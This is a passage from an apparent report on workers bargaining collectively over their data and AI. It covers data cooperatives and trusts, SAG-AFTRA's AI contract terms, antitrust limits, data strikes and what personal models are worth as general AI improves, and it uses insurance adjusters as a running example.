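A group of adjusters can hold out for a better price only if no member sells her files separately. One way to ensure this is to give control of everyone's files to an organization that decides for the whole group. The two main types are data cooperatives and data trusts. The working examples mostly handle medical records, gig work and farm data rather than professional expertise, but they have faced the problems that a pool of adjusters would face.

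### How the two forms work

A data cooperative belongs to its members, who decide together how it may use their data. In a data trust, trustees manage members' rights over their data under written terms, which a court can enforce.

| | Data cooperative | Data trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data or the rights | Members usually keep their rights and let the cooperative use the data | Trustees hold the rights, while the data can stay with members or a storage company |
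| Who decides | Members, by voting or through an elected board | Trustees, within the trust's terms |
| What duty it owes | Whatever its bylaws and cooperative law require | Undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries |
| How a member leaves | She resigns and withdraws her consent | She moves her rights to another trust or takes them back |
| Where the money goes | To members, or back into the cooperative | To the beneficiaries or the trust's stated purpose |

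Data cooperatives and data trusts can overlap. Development Gateway's *Deep Dive on Data Cooperatives* (2023) holds that a cooperative also owes its members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put their interests first. A trust's terms can require the trustees to consult members before every important decision.

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, favour trusts mainly for the strict duty they place on trustees. If a member complained, the trustees would have to show that they had acted loyally and prudently, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness. Trustees could draw a fee but not otherwise profit from the trust. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject the law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to give technology companies limited fiduciary duties towards their users, because a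 company can't be fully loyal to users while making as much money as possible from their data for its shareholders. An insurer that offered to look after its adjusters' files for them would have the same conflict.

Leaving is harder than it looks in the table once someone has trained a model on the pooled data. A member who resigns can keep her files out of the next round of training, but the existing model will still reflect them. The pool's rules would have to specify in advance whether she still receives a share of the income from that model.

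### The case for many competing trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence think individual ownership of data is unlikely and inadequate, because few people have the time or knowledge to supervise everyone who uses their data. Individual legal rights have a similar weakness. They cite a study in which a substantial share of organizations broke the law when replying to requests for personal data. Some large organizations told the researchers they had never received such a request, although the right to make one had existed for over fifteen years. A trustee acting for thousands of people would be harder to ignore. Delacroix and Lawrence compare data trusts to the freehold land societies of nineteenth-century Britain, which helped people without much money acquire the land they needed in order to vote.

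Some proponents of data trusts want there to be many of them because people disagree about how their data should be used. One trust might give medical researchers free access, another might try to earn as much as possible, and a cautious one might share very little. People could switch trusts if their views changed. For this to work, new trusts would have to be easy to set up, and members would need secure storage and the ability to move and erase their data.

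Competition among trusts gives members a choice, which protects them from a bad trustee, but it also weakens their bargaining position. Suppose an insurer's adjusters divide themselves among three trusts, and each trust bargains over its members' work as well as their files. The files from any one trust are enough to train an AI worth 60 in each job. If one trust holds out, the insurer can fill its members' jobs with an AI trained on another trust's files. Those members therefore add only 40 each over the AI and earn 20, the same as adjusters who bargain alone. A single trust for all the adjusters could get them 50 each.

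Delacroix and Lawrence also worry that the people who most need a trust won't join one, since the average person has little interest in the subject. They consider assigning anyone who doesn't choose a trust to a publicly funded default, much as some countries enroll workers in pension funds. They are wary of the paternalism and would want it to be very easy to leave. But a default trust would solve one of the hardest bargaining problems, because it would start with most people's data already in the pool.

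### Whether anyone can hold data in trust

In a 2019 report for the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, lawyers concluded that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires, and so cannot be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights rather than things. For example, a solicitor who keeps her clients' money in a bank account holds only a claim against the bank, but she can still hold that claim in trust for them. A data trustee would likewise hold members' legal rights to see, move and erase their data.

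That reply is convincing about trust law, but it doesn't settle which rights a person can hand over. Some are too personal to transfer, such as the right to vote or a license to practice dentistry. Delacroix and Lawrence see no similar reason to exclude data rights, but they acknowledge that people could not yet delegate to a trustee the GDPR rights their plan needs. They thought new legislation could allow this without breaching EU law.

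For work data, the bigger difficulty is that a trust can pool only the rights its members already have. An American adjuster would have very little to give a trustee, and a European one would mostly have rights to object to how her employer used her data. A data trust could help people use rights over their work data once a law or contract had created those rights.

The Open Data Institute also ran three short pilots, which ended in 2019, to study how organizations might share data. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and heating in the London borough of Greenwich. None gave individuals a way to bargain over the data.

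Two years later, Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran such projects or worked on related topics. Only one had considered how to use trust law. Most of the projects were companies, foundations or other nonprofits. Several respondents were impatient to see a working data trust, and some said the idea had become "somewhat of a fantasy".

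### Medical data in Switzerland

Cooperatives have a longer practical record. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences founded MIDATA, a nonprofit cooperative for health data, in 2015. Users open a free account, store copies of their medical records or let an app add data, and decide which research projects may use the data. One MIDATA app, for tracking pollen allergies, had 8,100 registered users by July 2018.

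Membership in MIDATA is separate from having an account. It costs a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs and carries one vote, according to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute say that a research proposal goes to an ethics board and then to a vote of the members. Each account holder still decides whether to take part. Members who give notice by the end of September leave at the end of the year and keep their accounts.

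MIDATA pays nothing for data and distributes no profits. It argues that payment could attract people who don't have the illness being studied, or tempt participants to report too often or incorrectly. A pool of adjusters would face the same problem. If it paid by the file, members could earn more by submitting hundreds of trivial claims, or notes that a chatbot had written.

MIDATA's members control the data in their accounts but have much less power over the people who want it. The accounts hold copies, so a hospital can still use its own records as far as the law allows, and a researcher who dislikes the cooperative's conditions can recruit patients another way. Members also don't charge for their data. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute found that the cooperative's money seemed to come mainly from private investment, including grants. A Swiss company directory, Online Info .ch's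 *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, still listed the cooperative as active in June 2026.

Open Humans, an American nonprofit, also relies on people's willingness to help research. It had 12,364 members in September 2021 and was funded by foundation grants. Members approve each use of their data separately, and the community can remove a project from the platform after a public review. Members can therefore refuse a use easily, but as with MIDATA, nobody is trying to get better terms for their work.

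### A cooperative for gig drivers

Driver's Seat came closer to the adjuster's situation because its members' data described their work. Founded in 2019, it offered a free app to people who drove or delivered for companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. At the start of a shift, the app showed which company was paying best in the area, then recorded the driver's hours, miles and pay, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, one of its funders. Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data* explains that drivers otherwise had little access to such information because the companies kept most of it to themselves.

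The cooperative sold combined data to cities and transport agencies for planning and policy. Colorado law guaranteed its members at least 51% of the board's votes and 51% of the profits. The elected board decided on every sale. A driver who disagreed could withdraw her consent and ask the cooperative to delete her data, but she could not veto what it did with other drivers' data.

The app could strengthen a driver's position even if no data was sold. Suppose Uber is paying her about $18 an hour one evening and the app shows that deliveries are paying $21. She now knows she has a better alternative and can switch to it. But drivers could not hurt Uber by withholding their data, because Uber already had a record of every trip. The cities had other sources too. Chicago, for example, requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and publishes much of the data.

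In 2021, the cooperative's only revenue came from selling data and analysis to public bodies, according to Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, although several foundations also supported it. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory described its work in the past tense and placed it in a phase of "reflection and introspection". The entry listed finding funding and competing for market share as its challenges. The cooperative had apparently stopped or paused its original work after about five years.

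Raising more money can cause a different problem. The Drivers Cooperative in New York, a ride-hailing service and not primarily a data cooperative, had raised only about $300,000 by June 2021, mostly as debt, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Its competitors had spent years using venture capital to subsidize fares and drivers' pay. For *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) interviewed 16 people and observed the cooperative for six months, finding that its efforts to grow eventually separated the members from the platform they were supposed to own.

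### Farm data and Māori speech

Farmers produce data that seed companies, dairies and machinery makers want. In the Netherlands, the cooperative JoinData lets them give and withdraw permission for companies to exchange data about their farms. Development Gateway's *An Agricultural Data Cooperative for Farmers and Farmer Cooperatives* (2023) reports the views of Djessie Donkers, who works for a Dutch farmers' group. She says many farmers don't know what their data is worth or what could happen if somebody misused it. She adds that they hesitate to share it because they see sharing as lost income or want to keep the data to themselves.

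Pools have a particular problem when people want to keep their data exclusive. An adjuster who has worked out how to spot a rare kind of fraud has more to lose by contributing her files than a colleague who handles only routine claims. If she stays out, the pool is left with the knowledge that buyers can most easily find elsewhere.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has kept control of scarce data, recordings of spoken Māori. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and collected more than 300 hours in about ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It has refused to sell them to outside companies, and makes them available only under a license that requires any use to benefit Māori people.

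Te Hiku is a community organization, not a formal data cooperative or data trust. Its position is strong because people trusted it with their voices, it kept the recordings on its own terms, and it could build something useful without selling them. Because it refused to sell, Te Hiku could still decide how its own recordings were used, but it could not control the whole supply of Māori audio. OpenAI used other people's recordings from the web, including some in Māori, to train Whisper, a competing speech recognition model.

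None of these organizations is known to have made a large AI company pay more or accept different terms by threatening to withhold its members' data. MIDATA and Open Humans can set conditions for researchers who want to use their platforms, and Te Hiku can refuse buyers. These powers are useful, but they give a buyer no reason to negotiate if it can get what it needs elsewhere.

### The EU's legal category

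The European Union officially recognized data cooperatives in its Data Governance Act, which began to apply in September 2023. According to *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing*, which discusses the proposal for the law, such cooperatives could help people "negotiate terms and conditions for data processing before they consent". The hope was that this would help patients, for instance, who otherwise must accept or reject whatever a hospital or company offers.

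The Act treats a data cooperative as an intermediary, which must notify a national authority, stay neutral, and not use the data it handles for its own purposes. That last rule protects members from an organization that collects their data and then competes with them, but it is ill-suited to a cooperative that wants to train a model on that data and sell the model's work. Delacroix and Lawrence had hoped that members could transfer their GDPR rights to trustees, but the Act left those rights with each person.

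Take-up was slow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules into another law, the Data Act, and making registration voluntary. This would save a small cooperative some paperwork. But neither version requires an AI company to negotiate with a cooperative or gives workers rights over files their employer already holds.

### Workers who own the AI they train

A pool that sells data loses much of its bargaining power once the buyer has a copy. It could instead train a model, keep the weights and charge for its use. *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 proposal, would let workers on online task marketplaces earn part ownership of the AI system they were training and receive royalties from it after it replaced their labor. The company commissioning the system would also benefit, because it could pay less upfront.

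In a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers said they were willing to give up 25% of their earnings to invest in a system's future performance. That is a large share for people on low pay, although agreeing to it in a survey is easier than going without the money. Suppose 100 workers each spend 200 hours on a model at a normal rate of $12 an hour. They would be investing $60,000 of their $240,000 in wages. If only one such model in four made money, each successful one would have to pay its workers $240,000 in royalties, equal to their full normal wages, for the average investor to break even.

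The proposal lists three problems: finding customers for the model, paying for its training, and rewarding contributors fairly. Finding customers is probably the hardest. A worker who labels images for a company gets paid even if the company's product fails, but the members of a cooperative need somebody to buy their model. They also have to keep spending on the model, because customers will leave once a newer general model does the job better.

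Royalties would give the workers income, but to have leverage they would also need the power to withdraw the model from a customer who depended on it.

Vana, a blockchain company, has tried to build something similar on a larger scale. People pool their data from services such as Reddit and receive digital tokens, which can carry votes and a claim on the pool's earnings. In 2025 Vana and another company, Flower AI, announced Collective-1, a language model trained partly on data from Vana's users. With about seven billion parameters, it was very small compared with the leading models of the time.

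Vana has said that it has more than a million users, but that figure doesn't show what contributors earned or whether an AI company would be worse off without their data. Google already gets Reddit posts from Reddit itself under the licensing deal described earlier, so a pool of Reddit users can withhold little from it beyond private messages and other material that Reddit doesn't license. Tokens can also weaken members' control, because if they trade freely, an investor who contributed no data could end up with more votes than the contributors. A cooperative that gives each member one vote avoids this but has more difficulty attracting investors.

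RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* recommends combining open models with private datasets that no AI company has. The organization wants trusted intermediaries to negotiate over these datasets or build their own models from them, with every individual free to opt out. It has helped create a legal framework for a collection of British choir recordings for AI training, working with the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst and others. It is also developing a tool with the OpenMined Foundation that would let news organizations manage permission to train on their articles.

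New recordings are a sensible place to start, because the choirs can agree on terms before anyone else has a copy. RadicalxChange expects unique datasets to give their owners "genuine leverage", which is reasonable if AI companies need that specific material. The choirs would have more power over a company that wanted their particular sound than over one that only wanted a model to sing in harmony and could record other choirs instead.

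### Costs, shares and the temptation to leave

A data pool has to cover many of its costs before it has many members. Suppose an adjusters' cooperative spends $600,000 a year on staff, lawyers and secure computers, and buyers pay it $300 a year for each member's files. With 500 members, it takes in $150,000 and needs a grant to cover the rest. It breaks even at 2,000 members, and with 10,000 it can pay each of them $240 a year. Half of the respondents in the 2021 survey by Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute reported 1,000 members or fewer. Most relied on philanthropy, public funds or private investors, and only a quarter described earning revenue from fees, data or analysis. Many of these projects were less than five years old, so some may have found customers since.

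Grants can fund a data pool through its early years, but they weaken its bargaining position because a buyer who knows when the money runs out can wait until shortly before then to make an offer.

Dividing the revenue is also difficult. The World Economic Forum's *The key to designing sustainable data cooperatives* (2022) warns that paying members in proportion to the data they contribute can fail, partly because members differ in how sensitive they are about sharing. It recommends "Robin-Hood-style adjustments" to the shares and warns that a bad payment rule can lead members to break away and form smaller groups.

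The earlier example of the three adjusters shows how hard this is to prevent. A model trained on all their files is worth 90 to the buyer. If the buyer and the cooperative split that equally, the cooperative has 45 to share. Chloe, the fire specialist, has only a tenth of the files, so payment by volume would give her 4.50. But her files add 20 to the value of any model, and she could get half of that, 10, by selling them herself.

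The cooperative could raise Chloe's share to 10, but Ana and Ben would each still have a reason to sell first. Either one's files are enough for a model worth 60, so whichever of them went to the buyer first could ask for 30. The cooperative would need 60 to match that for both, and it has only 45. No division of the money would remove the temptation, so the members would have to bind themselves, for example by giving the cooperative an exclusive license for five years.

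Such a license conflicts with the easy exit that Delacroix and Lawrence want and that MIDATA provides. A member who can take her data back at any time is well protected against a cooperative that treats her badly, but a buyer can then tempt her away during negotiations. A fixed term with a chance to leave every few years might be a tolerable compromise, though members would have to trust the cooperative a good deal before agreeing to it.

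Independent insurance adjusters would probably have the best chance of making a data cooperative work. They often own the copyright in their reports, and many insurers need them at the same time after a hurricane. A cooperative could store their reports, remove claimants' details and train a model on them to help its members work faster, which would benefit members even if no insurer bought access. If a buyer broke its terms, the cooperative could withhold reports from the next storm. But the large insurers would still have millions of claims from earlier storms, so the cooperative would have to show that its members' files added something to them.

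## Collective bargaining over data and digital copies of workers

The large insurers already have millions of old claims, but they still need the work their employees have yet to do. A union can withhold that work along with its members' data, which a data pool usually can't do. In some industries, a union can also get every large employer to accept the same terms, so none of them gains by holding out.

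A strike loses much of its force if the employer can run AI trained on its old records. The three adjusters in the earlier example could therefore claim only 20 each, even as a union, when their insurer owned the AI. If their contract forbade the insurer to use the AI during a strike, the insurer would get nothing without them, and they could claim 50 each without owning the AI or any of the data. American film and television actors won a similar rule in 2026, though only for digital copies of themselves.

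### What the actors won in 2023

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, bargains with an association that represents the major studios. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios originally wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day, and use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. After a 118-day strike, the studios accepted much narrower terms, which SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) summarizes for union members.

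The terms cover digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio must normally give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her, and she must separately sign or initial her consent. The studio also needs her consent for each use, based on a reasonably specific description of that use, unless the scene stays substantially as performed or scripted.

The studio then estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform the replica's scenes herself. It pays her for those days at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. An actor who earns $1,500 a day would get $6,000 for scenes that would have taken her four days, plus any residuals (further payments when a production is shown again). The studio therefore saves little on her wages by using the replica. This pay rule has exceptions, including actors on large flat fees and scenes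 in which the actor also appears in person.

An actor does not own her digital replica. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that the employer owns everything made from her work on a film, and that her right to refuse further uses is an exception the union bargained for. A studio can also decline to hire her if she won't be scanned, so an unknown actor may feel unable to refuse. The union has at least set minimum pay for what she agrees to.

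SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) describes how an actor can also have her own replica made and license it to a production she isn't working on. Such a replica is probably the closest thing to a personal model that any union contract covers. The union's 2023 contract requires studios to get the actor's consent and contribute to her pension and health plans, but leaves her fee to negotiation.

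### Paying a voice by the line

Video game performers struck for almost a year before approving their own AI terms in July 2025, according to TRT World. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports that when a game company uses a replica of a performer's voice, the performer receives a session fee for every 300 lines it generates, at about ten words a line. Paying by the line makes more sense than paying by the day when a computer can produce a month's dialogue in an afternoon. An adjusters' union could ask for a fee per hundred claims for the same reason.

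Speech that some games generate during play has its own minimum rates. Performers negotiate the price for other uses of replicas made outside union work, according to Mondaq's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement*.

Companies must also report how they used replicas within 90 days of a game's release, including which characters used one and how they calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. An adjuster who rented out a model would need such a report because she could not otherwise see how the insurer used the model's answers. The union still has to check that the reports are accurate.

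The best-known enforcement case began in May 2025, when the online game Fortnite introduced an AI version of Darth Vader's voice. The family of the late James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to it. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board because the game's production company had not notified the union or bargained with it. The union was defending other actors who had earned money by imitating Jones's Vader in games and were not protected by his family's consent.

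The union reportedly dropped the charge that July, after performers approved the new contract. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* relies on social media posts and notes that neither side had made an official statement, so the evidence is weak. Little public information exists about how much performers have earned from replicas or how often companies have used them without paying.

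### Actors who never existed

Consent rules do not protect an actor from being replaced by an AI character that resembles no real person. The 2023 contract let a studio use such a "synthetic performer" in a human role as long as it notified the union and bargained over payment, "if any". The problem became more concrete in 2025, when the London production company Particle6 promoted an AI actress called Tilly Norwood.

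Many people expected the union to demand that studios using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Two studio sources called this "Tilly tax" a nonstarter, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. In the contract agreed in May 2026, the studios instead declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one.

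The contract doesn't define "significant additional value." If the two sides disagree, the union can go to an arbitrator, who may award more than the human's wages. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That delay could be costly for a production that has already booked its stages and crew, and it may deter studios more than the vague standard does.

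The contract also strengthens actors' control of replicas, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). An actor who licenses a replica she made herself now gets at least the union's minimum day rate, and residuals where a human performance would earn them. During a strike, studios can't use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for these protections unless the union approves the new owner and that owner accepts them in writing. Similar transfer terms would have benefited Workshop Labs' customers.

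Training is the largest gap. A studio that is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a public, commercial AI system must tell the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license. The union can't veto the deal, and a studio that trains its own model has no such duty. After the 2023 negotiations, the union said it couldn't have won a ban on training while courts were still considering the law. It also said that employers only have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and that it isn't clear how much of AI those subjects cover.

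Members ratified the contract on June 4 with 91.42% in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted. The contract lasts four years, until June 30, 2030, which is a long time to wait before renegotiating terms on AI. The studios had asked for four years instead of the usual three.

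Actors are best protected when AI copies someone recognizable, because their union, SAG-AFTRA, can identify whose consent the studio needs and whose wage it should pay. An AI that learned to settle insurance claims from ten thousand adjusters would copy no one in particular. It would be more like Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, than a scan of a famous actor, so adjusters would need the kind of protection that SAG-AFTRA has found hardest to win.

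### Hotel workers in Las Vegas

The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, won privacy protections against tracking technology in its 2023 contracts with MGM, Caesars and Wynn. It also won a right to bargain over systems that track workers' locations or their messages to one another. Under the contracts, workers who lose their jobs to technology, including AI, receive $2,000 for each year they worked at the company.

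The severance pay doesn't depend on whose data trained the machine. A hotel that replaced a housekeeper with twenty years' service would have to pay her an extra $40,000, which would make replacing her less profitable and give her something to live on. She has no claim on the technology's later profits. The union had threatened to strike just before a Formula 1 race that would fill the city's hotels, and the companies couldn't replace thousands of cleaners and cooks with data they already had.

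Few American insurance workers belong to a union. They would need to form a union before they could negotiate anything similar, preferably before AI could do most of their work.

### Why information tends to sell for nothing

People who aren't in a union might still bargain together over what they know. Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers and other producers of information need to do this. Otherwise, like the owners of two equally good models, they undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of making another copy, which is almost nothing however much the information cost to discover.

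Some sellers of information have kept its price up through copyright and patents, which give them a temporary monopoly, and others by keeping it secret. The price also stayed up because extracting anything useful from a large body of information was hard. A rival insurer might have needed months to work out how a set of published court cases should change its settlement offers. AI can do much of this work quickly, so the people who wrote the useful material get a smaller share of its value.

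Vincent and colleagues expect most of the gains to go to whoever has enough capital to act on the information. In the extreme, they think investors might keep pooling their money until a few people, or one AI system, controlled most of it. That prediction is speculative, and their paper contains no model or data to show how likely it is. The argument about prices is stronger, but it applies best to information that several people can supply, because a seller with unique information doesn't face the same competition until somebody copies it.

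Under one proposal, each industry would form joint ventures to pool information and negotiate with AI companies through trusted representatives. These bodies would bargain over payment, what a company may build with the information, and what it must report. They would also try to stop companies from getting the same information without permission.

#### The risk of being an illegal cartel

Competing businesses that agree on a price usually break antitrust law. US law exempts unions of employees, but generally not independent contractors. The independent adjusters who seemed best placed to run a data cooperative would therefore take a legal risk if they used it to fix the price of their files.

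Vincent and colleagues want the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to issue guidance or "safe harbor" rules that would allow such bargaining. They also mention Parker immunity, which lets US states authorize some restrictions on competition. It comes from a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid California to keep raisin prices up by limiting how much growers could sell. A state might similarly create a board to license adjusters' data, but it would have to supervise the board and not let the sellers set their own prices.

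Joint licensing is sometimes legal without an antitrust exemption. ASCAP, an American organization of songwriters and music publishers, sells licenses that cover its members' whole catalog. A court order leaves members free to license their songs separately and lets a judge set the fee if ASCAP and a buyer disagree. Songwriters get a practical way to collect money, but ASCAP can't keep its music off the radio until stations pay more. A similar body for adjusters might bring them income without giving them much bargaining power.

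### RadicalxChange's three pathways

RadicalxChange, the organization behind the choir recordings described earlier, calls its version of this idea sectoral data bargaining. *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (Prewitt, 2025) compares it with two other ways of keeping AI from concentrating power. One is to spread the technology through open models, which works only if they stay nearly as capable as the best private ones. The other is state action, but Prewitt doubts that countries without leading AI companies will have much influence over those companies, and he fears that a government in control of the best AI would stop answering to its citizens.

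He concludes that the three should support one another. Governments would make it legally simple to set up data intermediaries, which would collect new datasets and use them to improve open models. In one of his examples, a medium-sized country's public hospitals pool all their medical records under a representative who answers to the citizens. They train a medical AI on the records and sell its services abroad.

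Prewitt concedes that specialized data probably won't be critical to the best general models. The hospitals' bargaining power would come from having a competitive product of their own, which they could still sell if a large AI company refused to deal with them. This makes more sense than threatening to withhold data that the company can do without, but the hospitals would have to keep up with the company's models in medicine.

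He also insists that intermediaries must sometimes act against the wishes of individual members, as unions do. That is hard to reconcile with the right to opt out that RadicalxChange also wants, since members who leave can sell separately. Under US labor law, once a majority of workers in a group chooses a union, the union represents all of them, and the employer can't make individual deals that undercut the contract. An adjuster who wanted to sell her training data to her own employer might need the union's agreement if the law treated the sale as part of her working conditions.

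### How much data a strike would have to withdraw

A data strike can fail even if nobody breaks ranks, because models often lose little when part of their data disappears. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarized the results in a formula:

*prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28*

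*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For comparison, it also uses the square-root rule from the Amazon sales forecasts, under which quadrupling the data doubles its value.

| Share of data withdrawn | Rise in the language model's error | Fall in value under the square-root rule |
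|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 29% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 68% |

The middle column slightly understates the effect of a strike because it includes 1.69 of error that no amount of data would remove. Halving the data raises the remaining error by about 14%. Even so, a strike by a tenth of the people who write on the internet would hardly affect a general model if their writing resembled everyone else's. Ten fire specialists could do more damage to a claims model if they held the only records of how to investigate fires.

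These figures also assume that the company trains a new model without the strikers' data, but it usually already has a trained model and copies of the old records. Suppose an insurer has ten years of claims data, with the same amount from each year, and its adjusters withhold all their data for another year. The insurer would train on ten years of data instead of eleven, and under the square-root rule it would lose about 5% of the data's value. If the adjusters stopped work instead, unsettled claims would begin to pile up the same day.

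Old data loses value as repair costs and policies change. The insurer could fill some of the gaps with practice claims invented by a language model, but these would not show what a new roof costs this month. The insurer could learn that from builders' bills without asking an adjuster. The adjusters' data would be harder to replace if they had inspected damage that nobody else saw.

*On AI-driven Job Apocalypses and Collective Bargaining for Information* (Vincent, 2025) suggests that people might also gain leverage from data used to test AI. An insurer may be unwilling to let a model settle injury claims until experts have judged its decisions on cases that were not in its training data. The experts could refuse to help, but a useful test might need only a few hundred cases, so the insurer could pay a handful of retired adjusters to judge them.

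### People outside the agreement

A company may also look for a supplier the union doesn't represent, perhaps in another country. An American insurer might learn a good deal about water damage from a Canadian insurer's claims, though less about American courts. One reason SAG-AFTRA gives for not seeking a complete ban on AI is that it has no control over companies outside its contracts.

Rules about using AI handle this better than rules about training it. The 2026 limits on synthetic performers apply to the studios that signed the contract, even if a foreign company made the performer from foreign data. They don't stop that company from making its own film and competing with the studios for viewers. An insurance union would have the same problem if customers moved to cheaper insurers that hadn't signed its contract.

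Members also have different interests. The actors partly avoid a fight over how to divide the money by having the union set minimums while better-known performers negotiate higher pay for themselves. Pay for a replica is based on the actor's own daily rate, so a star gets more than a beginner for the same number of days. This is easier than dividing one payment among the thousands of people who helped train a model.

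Agreements can hurt people who had no say in them. If experienced adjusters made AI expensive only for the claims they handle, their employer might automate trainees' work instead, leaving fewer ways into the job. Customers might also pay higher premiums. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that organized workers could form an unhealthy "labor cartel". That danger seems small in insurance now because so few workers are organized, but a group strong enough to stop an AI company could also exclude newcomers.

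### A union rate for personal models

Individuals could own personal models while a union set the terms for renting them, as SAG-AFTRA now does with replicas that actors make themselves. Each owner would keep her model's weights and decide which jobs to accept. The union would set a minimum price, require reports on use, and withdraw every member's model from work during a strike.

A minimum price would not help every owner. In the earlier example, Ana's model saves an insurer $20 on each claim, Ben's saves $18, and each costs $1 to run. Competition leaves Ana with a profit of $2 a claim and Ben with nothing. If the union sets a minimum price of $10, the insurer would gain $8 a claim by using Ben's model. Ana can match that gain while charging $12, so her profit rises to $11 and Ben still gets no work. For him to benefit, the union would have to take part of Ana's fee and share it among members.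 A levy of $4 on a million claims would raise $4 million, enough to give each of 1,000 members $4,000, and would leave Ana a profit of $7 a claim.

The minimum would also fail if the insurer could pay $1 a claim to rent an outsider's model that saved $15 a claim. The insurer would gain $14 from that model, so Ana could charge no more than $6, but the union's minimum would be $10. The adjusters would need the insurer to pay into their fund for every claim settled by AI, whoever had made the AI. This is the idea behind the Tilly tax, which the studios rejected for film and television, although TheWrap refers to one for commercials. To win such a payment, the adjusters would probably have to be able to strike while the insurer still needed them, but they wouldn't have to own any models.

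## What a personal model is worth as general AI improves

A buyer will pay no more for using a personal model than the extra value it provides over the buyer's next best option. Suppose an insurer has a batch of storm claims to settle and can use either an adjuster's personal model or a general model. After computing costs, the adjuster's model is worth $980 to the insurer and the general model is worth $900, so the adjuster can charge at most $80. If a new general model is worth $970, she can charge at most $10, even though her own model works as well as before.

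She could retrain her model on a newer base model, which would probably improve it too. But there is a limit to how well anyone can settle a routine claim, so the gap between the two models would probably still shrink.

The result is different if the general model lacks a fact rather than a skill. Suppose the whole $80 comes from knowing which local builders can start this week. The improved general model still lacks this information, so adding it raises the value from $970 to $1,050, and she can still charge $80. She might be able to charge more, because a better model could make better use of the same list. But she has to phone the builders every week, and she could send the insurer what she learns in a short message. The insurer would be paying for her calls and wouldn't need a model of her.

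Cheaper computing also makes it easier for the insurer to do without her model. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology ever did. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). If a claim contains 50,000 tokens of documents and the model writes 5,000, the bill is $0.60, about what the median adjuster earns in a minute. For another $1.20, the insurer could run the model twice more and compare the three answers. If that worked as well as her model, and hers also cost $0.60 to run, her fee could be no more than $1.20 a claim.

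Many buyers don't need the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. An insurance adjuster whose model slightly improves settlements that are already good would need to find claims where a slight improvement matters, such as those for serious injuries.

### Pay and the cost of computing

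Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what people would earn once AI could do all economically valuable work, his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He is a Yale economist and also advises Anthropic on economics. In his model, either people or computers can do any job:

*work done = hours of human work + computing used ÷ α*

α (alpha) is the amount of computing that replaces an hour of a person's work. Suppose α is 10 units for claims adjusting, and each unit of computing produces $3 of value in its other uses. An insurer would then pay an adjuster at most $30 an hour, because above that it would do better to use computers. Her pay stays above zero because each hour she works frees 10 units of computing for other uses. But if a better algorithm cuts α to 4, the limit falls to $12 an hour.

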